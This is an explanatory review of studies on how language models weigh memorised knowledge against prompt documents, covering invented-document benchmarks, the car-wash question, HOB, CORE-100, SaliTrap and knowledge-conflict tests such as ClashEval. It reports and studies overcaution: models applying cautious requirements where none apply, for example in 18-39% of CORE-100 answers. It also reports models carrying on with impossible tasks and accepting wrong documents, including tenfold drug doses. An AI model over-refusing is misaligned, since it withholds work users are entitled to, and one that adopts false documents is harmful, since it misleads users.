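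Each document has 12 questions, three of each of four types, for 1,200 in all. One type only requires finding a stated fact. The other three, which the researchers call reasoning questions, require arithmetic, working with dates or drawing some other inference. Within each type, one question has an answer that changes with the invented details and one has an answer that stays the same. The third has no answer in the document, so the model should decline to answer it.

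Consistency rules keep the invented documents coherent. If an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in order, and values stay near the originals, so that no one has a lifespan of 800 years. The researchers also checked that the invented names did not appear on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the material, and 15 people then spent about 200 hours checking it, correcting almost half of the questions and answers.

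The researchers made ten invented versions of each document and tested nine models, which had to answer from the document alone. The table gives accuracy over all questions, then two figures for reasoning questions whose answer changes.

| Model | Real documents (%) | Invented documents (%) | Loss on reasoning questions (points) | Wrong answers that match the real-world answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
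| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

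All nine models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on the reasoning questions whose answers change. The losses were usually largest on inference questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.37 points over all questions, but its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, nearly 1.8 times as high. Tighidet and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in one model, and more reasoning did not remove its accuracy gap.

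When the answer stayed the same, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. Replacing only the names significantly lowered accuracy for one of these, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, as did replacing only the dates and numbers for another, Qwen3.5 35B.

Some of the loss may not come from reasoning. All nine models also did worse, six of them significantly, when they only had to find a stated fact that the researchers had changed. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on these questions, almost as much as on the reasoning questions. Unfamiliar names may be harder to find and reproduce. A flaw in a replacement rule would also lower scores only on the invented versions, but the researchers' extensive checks make that a less likely explanation for a loss shared by all nine models.

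These results mainly measure how much prior knowledge helps. A model has little relevant knowledge that could override a document whose details are all invented. With a real document, prior knowledge can confirm what the model reads or make up for careless reading. The gap between results on the two kinds of document therefore doesn't measure how often prior knowledge misleads a model.

Documents that mix real and invented details come closer to measuring that, because a familiar name may appear beside a false date. Tighidet and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of the details at random and tested seven models. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details rose, was lowest between 50% and 80%, and then recovered slightly in six of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.67% to 91.88% when 80% of the details were invented, and scored 92.30% when all of them were.

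A conflict between memory and text could explain the dip, since no such conflict can arise when none of a document's details are familiar. But the recovery was less than one percentage point in every model, and the researchers did not show that it was statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that half-familiar documents are the hardest.

### How often the remembered answer comes back

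A score alone doesn't show whether a model's mistakes come from memory. In base 9, answering 89 to 27 + 62 suggests that the model used the usual base-10 rule, while answering 101 suggests that it made a slip in applying the new one, but both are scored as errors. Each invented question in MemoReason has a real twin, so Tighidet and colleagues could check whether a wrong answer was the right answer to the twin.

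When models answered reasoning questions incorrectly, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Between 1.0% and 3.2% of failed answers matched it, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 325 of 3,000 attempts, and about six or seven of those failures gave the real-world answer.

Because invented names might give a model nothing to remember, the researchers kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers, so that a document about a famous person now contained false figures. Still, only 2.0% to 3.2% of failures matched the real-world answer in the four models they tested.

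Familiar content helps the models, but when they fail without it, they seldom give the remembered answer. This undermines the simplest version of the recitation argument, in which a model skips the reasoning and produces a stored answer. On altered puzzles, by contrast, many errors repeat the stock solution. The errors probably differ because the questions in MemoReason were new, so a model could know the facts in an article without having a stored answer to the question.

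Memory could still affect an intermediate step. Suppose a real club existed from 1920 to 1931, a span of 11 years, and the altered document changes the dates to 1925 and 1940, a span of 15 years. A model that remembers 1920 but reads 1940 will answer 20. This error comes from prior knowledge, but the researchers' count would miss it because 20 does not match the real-world answer. The low figures therefore rule out copying whole answers from memory as the main cause of failure, but they do not rule out the influence of single remembered facts.

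Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether the loss from replacing real names with invented ones depends on how often the real names appear in the training text. If more exposure made a model's knowledge more useful, the loss should be larger for documents whose names are more common. They found no clear relation for OLMo 3 7B Think, whose training text is open to inspection (a correlation of −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero). However, they averaged the counts across each document's names, which is a crude measure of what the model knows about any one of them.

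### Correct answers without the needed facts

A model can also reach a correct answer from memory instead of reasoning from the given facts. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) tests for this by removing information, rather than changing it, in 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new phrases.

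For each example in a puzzle, they counted the questions that need a word found only in that example, then deleted the example with the highest count. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Deleting that example leaves two questions without a word they need. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was essential in this sense.

Three leading models received the original and shortened puzzles, with instructions to say when the information was insufficient. They rarely said so, and they often gave the correct answer even without the essential example. A model that relied only on the examples should have had trouble producing a word that none of them contained.

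The olympiad published these puzzles between 2010 and 2025, so the models may have seen them with their solutions, or may know some Pali. But Majmudar and Filatova treat every distinct string of letters between spaces as a separate word, so an "essential" word may share its stem or ending with words that remain, and a good solver could reconstruct it without recalling it. They therefore leave open how the models reached the correct answers. Another benchmark they cite, LingOly-TOO, changes the surface form of olympiad puzzles to control for memorisation. Deleting examples from these altered puzzles would help to separate recall from reconstruction.

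## Requirements the question leaves unstated

In the tests with changed rules, the prompt stated the fact that decided the answer, but everyday questions often leave that fact out. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four answered that he should walk, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

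A model learns from training that a car wash can only wash a car that is there, and it also learns the rule of thumb that people walk short distances. These two pieces of prior knowledge conflict in this prompt. Nothing in the prompt contradicts what the model remembers, so telling it to trust the prompt over its memory would not resolve the conflict. The model has to work out which part of its knowledge matters for the stated goal. Many people who discussed the question online connected it with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In the broad sense used in that discussion, the frame problem is the problem of identifying which of the many unstated facts matter.

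### The question put to 53 models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper's gateway to many providers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose walking. When Wunderlich repeated the test ten times, five models chose driving, the right answer, every time and 33 never did. GPT-5 chose it seven times and Gemini 2.5 Pro four times.

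Some of the reasoning was strange. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash, then recommended walking anyway. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving in the single-run test, but only because it argued that producing the food a walker burns pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It gave similar arguments in the next ten runs but chose walking each time.

A polling company gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Some of the others may have answered too fast. But the question doesn't include the car's location, and someone who has already left it at the car wash should walk.

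The test also has no version in which walking is right. One of the five reliable models was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, which did better than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash Lite may have taken the requirement into account, or it may just tend to answer "drive", and ten correct answers to this one question are consistent with either.

### What happens when the distance changes

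In the September 2026 version of *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues tested how distance affects the choice between walking and driving in seven models whose parameters are publicly available. They measured the log-odds of "walk" against "drive", so a positive value favours walking. The models did not write any reasoning first. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both a trip to the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop.

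Distance should affect whether a model recommends walking or driving to the coffee shop. A sensible model would favour walking at 10 metres and driving at 100 kilometres, so its curve would fall from positive to negative. The car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance, so a model that based its answer on this requirement would produce a flat curve below zero.

None of the seven did. Their car-wash curves fell with distance much as their coffee-shop curves did, only from a lower starting point. If d is the distance and k a positive number that differs between models, the pattern is roughly

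log-odds(car wash, d) ≈ log-odds(coffee shop, d) − k

The requirement makes driving more likely, but distance still affects the choice.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m (log-odds) | Car wash at 10 m (log-odds) | Average shift over all distances | Shortest tested distance at which driving to the car wash wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
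| Qwen3 14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3 32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B prefers driving to the car wash at every distance, mainly because it hardly favours walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The requirement therefore only has to shift its preference modestly. The average shift is 2.5, about the same as for three of the models that get the question wrong, while Qwen3 4B's is four times as large. When the errand is to have a flat tyre replaced, GPT-OSS-120B's average shift is only 0.5, and it prefers walking at the shortest distances.

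The formula is only approximate. For Qwen3 8B, the gap between the two curves is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9. Li and colleagues report that the two curves correlate at 0.80 or more in every model, but a high correlation shows only that they fall together. A car-wash curve half as steep as the coffee-shop curve could correlate with it perfectly.

A perfectly flat curve may also be too strict a standard. Suppose a model accounts for the requirement but assigns a 1% probability to the car already being at the car wash. Its log-odds of walking would be about −4.6 at 10 metres and would fall as the distance grew, because a long walk makes no sense wherever the car is. The curve would slope but stay below zero, so the stronger evidence of a mistake is that six of the seven models give walking the higher probability at short distances.

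We can't tell from these measurements how a model will answer in ordinary use. When Li and colleagues scored six wordings of the car-wash question by log-odds, GPT-OSS-120B correctly chose driving on all six. But in Wunderlich's ten runs, where it had to produce an answer with its reasoning, it was right only once. The study of the curves also covers only three errands, all of which require taking a car somewhere.

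### Five kinds of requirement

To see whether the problem extends beyond cars, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts that they gave to 14 models ten times each. The prompts pit a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against one of five kinds of requirement. On the basic prompts, where the requirement applies, the models' average accuracy was:

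- 61.5% for presence, where something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash
- 91.0% for capability, where the proposed means can't do the job, like carrying a sofa home on foot
- 93.3% for validity, where a precondition fails, like driving on a flat tyre
- 83.9% for scope, where a business doesn't offer the service, like tyre repair at a petrol station
- 81.7% for procedure, where a step or opening time gets in the way, like a shop that has closed

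The car-wash question therefore belongs to the hardest family, and models do better on the other families than this question suggests. Even within the hardest family, accuracy ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Models were also more accurate when the cue was weaker. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions with cues of different strength. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest cue, 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest.

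In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Li and colleagues gave a bleaker summary, stressing that no model exceeded 75%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.6%. That score counted a prompt as solved only if all ten answers were correct, so a model that was right 95% of the time on every prompt would be expected to score only about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The score also covered all 500 prompts, including those with no requirement to notice, and Li and colleagues warn in the September version that it does not measure how well models overcome a misleading cue. On the basic prompts with a requirement, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly 90.9% of the time and got all ten answers right on 84.5% of prompts.

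Another main finding in the March version was that the distance influenced the decision 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal. The September version adds other ways of removing or replacing each phrase. The ratio ranges from 0.5 to 38 depending on the method, so the researchers now treat it only as a rough ranking.

HOB also contains prompts without the requirement, but many of them differ too much from the originals to form matched pairs. In the car-wash scenario, for example, the user wants to pick up a gift card for a friend's birthday instead of washing a car. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by about ten words on average. Li and colleagues now use HOB only to show how broad the problem is.

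### CORE-100 and the opposite mistake

CORE-100 is a stricter test with 100 matched pairs. The two versions in each pair differ in one fact and by at most two words in length. At least four of five human raters had to prefer the action that respects the requirement when it applied, and at least four of five had to prefer the other action when it didn't. Two other people checked that nothing else had changed.

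The researchers discarded scenarios whose requirement was doubtful. For example, many jewellers do replace watch batteries, and household bleach can be used to chlorinate a pool. HOB's car-wash scenario (A1-001) was among those that failed the checks even after a rewrite. The car-wash question began this research, but it may be less clear-cut than it looks when both halves of the pair have to pass.

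Ten models answered each prompt seven times in July 2026, choosing between two options. The table uses the measures defined earlier for matched pairs.

| Model | Correct when the requirement applies (%) | Over-application (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 0.82 |
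| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 19.2 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 22.6 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.1 | 24.9 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 23.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96.5 | 9.8 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it comes first on the one-sided score. But in 18.4% of its answers it also followed requirements that did not apply, which puts it fourth on selectivity. All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them. A one-sided test therefore overstates their performance by 4 to 11 percentage points compared with balanced accuracy.

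Models missed requirements mostly in the 16 presence scenarios, where they were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% in the other families. GPT-5.4 got 47% of its presence answers right and every answer right in the other four families. On average, the models chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Over-application, by contrast, was common in every family, at 19% to 28%.

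Over-application matters a good deal for what the test shows about reasoning. GPT-5.4's most frequent answer was the cautious option in both versions of 29 scenarios, so its correct answers to one half of those pairs are poor evidence that it noticed the deciding fact. Over-application matters less in practice, because leaning towards the cautious option is defensible for many of these errands, as with the peanut allergy, and the "right" answers in CORE-100 are only everyday preferences.

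The human scores are not a fair benchmark for the best models. They come from the same ratings that Li and colleagues used to select the scenarios, and the team dropped any scenario on which the raters disagreed much. They acknowledge that this makes the human result optimistic. New raters might well score below 0.87, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over people, with a score of 0.88, could be larger than it appears. The test is also limited to English texts drafted by Claude, and its forced choice between two actions doesn't allow clarifying questions, such as where the car is.

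By July 2026, some models may have been trained on the famous car-wash question, which could raise their accuracy when the requirement applies. Matched pairs partly correct for this, because a model that has only learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash appears will also give that answer for someone collecting a gift card, which lowers its selectivity.

The division of models into types is less stable than the overall pattern, and a model's apparent type evidently can change with the test items. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) sorted 14 models by which mistake they made more often on an earlier set of 100 scenarios, used in August. Seven mainly over-applied requirements, five were balanced, and the two GPT-OSS models mainly missed requirements. On the validated pairs in September, GPT-OSS-120B over-applied requirements almost twice as often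 as it missed them, and GPT-5.4, previously balanced, over-applied them far more often.

Automatic grading can also make models appear to over-apply a requirement. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions described the requirement, GPT-5.4 marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to versions where the requirement did not apply. When the instructions left the requirement out, all 480 grades were right. The CORE-100 results avoid this problem because a simple program read the chosen option from each answer.

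### Impossible tasks with plenty of numbers

SaliTrap, a benchmark from July 2026, tests somewhat newer models on harder questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 requests in Chinese that no one could carry out as described. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel whose outlet must stay open, carrying up to 8 kilograms per trip at 8 yuan a trip. A simple calculation gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would drain out of the funnel. Another asks for a study plan, starting the day after tomorrow, to improve the result of an exam whose marks have already come out.

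A model passed if it pointed out the impossibility and did not go on with the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%, including MiniMax-M2.7 at 8.8%.

These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in daily use, as Wu and colleagues note. During construction, they tried each request on strong models and kept versions that those models failed. If a model spotted the problem too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better. Claude Opus 4.7 did this rewriting and also judged the answers at that stage, so its first-place ranking is hard to interpret.

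Requests with more numbers had lower pass rates, and this held within all four types of impossibility that the benchmark covers. This suggests that numbers prompt models to calculate before checking whether the task makes sense. But requests with more numbers may also differ in length or complexity. The HOB scenarios that vary only the strength of a cue are better evidence that the cue itself does harm.

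Models did not always overlook the impossibility. GLM-5.1 noticed it early but continued with the task in 44.0% of all its responses. Wu and colleagues report that this model complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap, but they leave out every response in which it recognised the trap and refused. Including those responses lowers the figure to about 56%. For GPT-5.5, the same correction lowers it from 68.2% to about 28%. Some of the responses that continued with the task may have been useful, for instance if a model warned that the funnel would leak and then worked out the trips for a bucket.

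The researchers argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the impossibility but carried on, and asked about the fact alone, without the task. The models then gave a satisfactory answer at least 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, since they had already noticed the problem once, and it doesn't show whether the models had the knowledge in the cases where they never mentioned the problem.

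SaliTrap also doesn't include feasible versions of its impossible requests (for example, the same sand job but with a bucket), so a model that objected to every request would score 100%.

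## Documents that contradict what the model remembers

In a knowledge conflict, unlike in the car-wash question, a document in the prompt contradicts what the model remembers. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because facts change after a model's training ends. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give the example of a model that was trained before the 2026 World Cup final and remembers Argentina as the champions, while a later article reports that Spain beat them. Such conflicts can arise in ordinary use, because many assistants now search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the prompt.

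Disagreements between documents, or within a model's memory, can look like conflicts between a document and what the model remembers. Documents sometimes disagree harmlessly. *Who's Who* (2024) collects questions about people and things that share a name. Two accurate Wikipedia articles can, for example, give different dates of birth for two people with the same name. A model's memory can be inconsistent if, for example, its training text contained contradictory versions of a fact. This matters for tests of knowledge conflict because a document has little to contradict if the model has no settled answer.

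### Creating a conflict on purpose

To create a conflict, a researcher finds out how the model would answer a question, prepares a document that supports a different answer, and then asks the question with that document in the prompt.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, edited existing passages. In a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". They then asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The correct answer according to the edited passage is Taiwan. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly with the original passage.

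Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked each model for an answer and some background to support it, for instance that Demis Hassabis is the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. They then replaced Hassabis with Jeff Dean and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting the new answer. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they showed the model its own background passage and dropped the question if its answer changed. Models changed their answers on between 2.3% (Llama 2 70B) and 16.6% (Vicuna 33B) of questions about people, places and works, so some of the answers they give from memory are close to guesses.

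Both teams report a memorisation ratio. If f_m is how often the model gives the remembered answer and f_d how often it gives the document's answer, the ratio is

f_m / (f_m + f_d)

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the model's remembered answer nor the document's. Suppose a model gives the remembered answer to 20 questions out of 100, the document's answer to 40, and something else to the other 40. Its ratio is 20 out of 60, or 33%, although it gave the remembered answer to only 20% of the questions.

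### Two early results that seemed opposed

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a Google model that they trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. After training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, T5 kept the original answer up to 20% of the time and seldom gave the substitute more than half the time. After training on questions about news articles, it kept the original up to 75% of the time. Larger versions relied more on memory. On questions that appeared in the training set, or whose answers did, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion).

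These results don't show that models ignore documents in general. The model had just learned the answers to many of the test questions during training. For the model that the researchers later used to test a remedy, the ratio was only 1.5% on questions whose answers were not in the training set. Many training passages also didn't contain the answer, which would teach a model not to depend on them. When Longpre and colleagues trained the model on passages that always contained the answer, it relied on memory much less.

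Xie and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and found that whether the models accepted contradictory evidence depended on how it was written. When the researchers only swapped words in a passage, the models often kept the remembered answer, even though they were instructed to use the evidence. For example, one edited sentence called London the capital of the USA and went on to mention the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. When the evidence was a fluent passage written from scratch, the models readily accepted it. The two papers therefore agree about edited passages, and they seem to contradict each other only when edited passages are compared with fluent ones.

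When the prompt contained one passage supporting each answer, the models tended to prefer the answer they remembered. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but that may be too harsh. Two equally reliable passages that support opposite answers cancel out, so a reader is left with their earlier belief. The preference is a bias only if it is stronger than the model's original confidence justifies.

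### What tips the balance

Fouilhé and colleagues measured the effect of better evidence on 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. When they replaced the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models became more likely to give the document's answer, by a median of 19 percentage points.

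Fluent passages are also longer than the bare statement, so the researchers tried padding the statement with text about plant cells. For Pythia 2.8B, an older research model, 128 tokens of padding raised the share of answers that followed the document from 29% to 93%. The padding had nothing to do with Poland, so it can't have worked by supporting the statement. In other model families, padding often lowered the share, by up to 39 points, so length alone doesn't explain why fluent passages helped everywhere. The paper's abstract says that unrelated prose can have the same effect as supporting text, but the results show this reliably only for the larger Pythia models.

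The amount of evidence seems to matter too, though the support for this is less direct. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues with several passages per question. When the researchers edited some passages so that they no longer supported an answer, models largely ignored the edits and still gave an answer that the passages mentioned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models in those experiments used memory less than 3.6% of the time when they had 50 to 100 passages.

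Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagree because they compared three different situations: the model sees only the document, it gives its own answer before seeing the document, or the instructions specify which source to use. To test this, Jeripity Venkata put 450 questions to five models and grouped the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each document was a single sentence with a replacement answer, such as one that named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*. The table shows how often each model followed the document. Its last column covers a separate set of 100 questions.

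| Model | Document only, obscure / famous (%) | After giving its own answer, obscure / famous (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 50.6 |

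Most models accepted nearly any claim when they were shown the sentence alone. After they had given their own answer, four of the five stuck to famous facts much more often than to obscure ones. The paper warns that GPT-5.5 follows a false document 94.6% of the time even on well-known facts, but the 94.6% is for obscure facts, and the rate for famous facts is 71.0%.

Llama's resistance was sometimes justified because the claims were implausible. One sentence linked John Farrow to *Breaking Bad*, which began decades after he died, and another made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Accepting such a claim doesn't always replace a correct answer, since the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document.

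Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the document 100% of the time when told to answer only from it. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost never followed the document, but DeepSeek and Llama still often did. The second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so it did more than tell the models which source to use.

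The figures in the last column also seem to leave out answers that matched neither the document nor memory. The paper's results for obscure, moderately known and famous facts add up to these totals only if Claude gave such an answer to 34 of the 100 questions and Gemini to 49. Claude would then have given its remembered answer to 61% of the questions, not the 92.4% the paper suggests. Evidently, the two models can reject a document's answer more easily than they can recall the right one.

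Jeripity Venkata took from Longpre and Xie the idea that document quality decides the first situation, and did not vary quality in the new experiment. The fluent passages that Fouilhé and colleagues used are better evidence for it. Their results also show how little we can learn about a model from a single rate. For Qwen3 14B, switching the prompt from a question-and-answer format to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points.

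Evidence for an effect of familiarity was also mixed. Seventeen of the 31 models answered from memory instead of the document clearly more often for countries that people write about often, but Qwen3 32B, the largest model tested, showed no such pattern. Larger models generally relied more on memory. One reason may be that small models did not know the answers. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, even when no document gave a conflicting answer.

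How firmly a model holds an answer may also depend on what else it believes. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) compare "Paris is in France" with "Oslo is in Norway". A model might give both the same probability but also consider it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile. They trained classifiers on the internal states of 12 models to estimate how probable each belief remained when combined with other statements that the model did not reject. They define a belief's stability as the share of those statements that leave its estimated probability above a threshold.

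When someone repeatedly challenged the model, less stable beliefs changed more than stable ones with the same initial probability in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. The challenges came in conversation, so the result may not apply to documents, but it suggests that how easily a memory is overturned depends on more than the model's initial confidence in it.

### How much a document should count

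A report is a stipulation if the user asks only for a summary of it, or what year it gives for a treaty. If the user asks when the treaty was signed and attaches the report to help, the report is evidence that the model has to weigh.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, one from memory and one from the document. Let m be the probability that memory is right before the model reads the document, and r the probability that a document of this kind is right. By Bayes' rule, if the two make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of the document's answer are

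[(1 − m) / m] × [r / (1 − r)]

If a model is 70% sure of the answer it remembers, and a document that is right 90% of the time contradicts it, the odds in favor of the document's answer are (0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.1), or about 3.9 to 1. That is a probability of 79%. If the model is 99% sure, the odds are (0.01/0.99) × 9, or about 1 to 11, and the probability falls to 8%. The model should therefore accept the document's answer in the first case and keep its own in the second. When there are only two possible answers, it should trust whichever source is more reliable.

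Most questions have more than two possible answers, so memory and document could both be wrong. If mistakes are spread evenly over many wrong answers, the odds between memory and document stay the same. In the 70% example, the document's answer then has a probability of about 73%, the remembered answer 19%, and all the others together 8%.

An absurd claim deserves less trust than a plausible one from the same source, because real mistakes are not spread evenly across the possible answers. A model may assign only 70% probability to one person having directed a film, but almost all of the remaining 30% will go to people other than someone who had died decades earlier. A document naming the dead person would therefore have to be far more reliable than one naming a plausible director to make its claim likely.

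The calculation also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is right only 90% of the time when it is 99% sure, it should give equal weight to its memory and a document that is right 90% of the time. Memory also becomes less accurate with age. Suppose a model was 99% sure who held an office when its training ended two years ago, and the office has a 10% chance of changing hands each year. The model's memory now has about a 0.99 × 0.9², or 80%, chance of being right. If a document that is right 90% of the time disagrees, the model should favor the document, which has about a 69% chance of being correct.

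In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports tests by her group in which altered documents moved models more on facts that never change than on facts that change over time or depend on one's point of view. If models discounted old memories as the calculation requires, they would give way most easily on facts that change. A fact's changeability predicted resistance more consistently than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and the frequency of Wikidata edits did not, but almost all of those questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film. Neither result suggests that models discount old memories in this way.

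Whether a model should rely on the document or its own memory can also depend on what the user wants to know. Jeripity Venkata reports that in *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible false document.

### Wrong documents with graded errors

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tests whether models can tell good documents from bad ones. Its more than 1,200 questions, written with GPT-4o's help, cover six domains: drug dosages, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places. The drug questions come from a reference site for clinicians. One asks for the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin for adults with an overactive bladder.

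They then introduced errors of different sizes into the documents. They multiplied doses, records and numbers in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, respectively.

The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer when the document was wrong and the model's memory was right, and when the reverse was true.

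| Model | Adopts a wrong document (%) | Adopts a right document (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 86.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 79.3 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 21.5 |

The abstract states that models follow a wrong document over their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, but this is true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The paper's "context bias" measure makes the problem look smaller because its values, such as 15.7% for Claude Opus, are half the rates in the table.

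The last column resembles selectivity, though the two rates come from different questions rather than matched pairs. GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted correct documents equally often and differed mainly in how often they accepted wrong ones. Claude Opus scored 74.3% and GPT-4o scored 61.5% on the paper's accuracy measure, which works like balanced accuracy. A model that always followed the document would score 50%.

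All the models followed a document less often as its error grew, as they should when weighing evidence. A 20% error in a dose is hard to spot, so it is reasonable for a model to follow the reference page over its own memory, even though its answer is wrong. Accepting ten times the correct dose is harder to justify. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed the document 30% less often than GPT-4o.

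For the three models whose token probabilities were available, Wu, Wu and Zou also found that a model followed the document less often when it gave its original answer a higher probability. The slope of this relationship ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across the domains. Even at −0.45, raising the probability of the original answer from 0 to 100% would lower the rate of following the document by only 45 percentage points.

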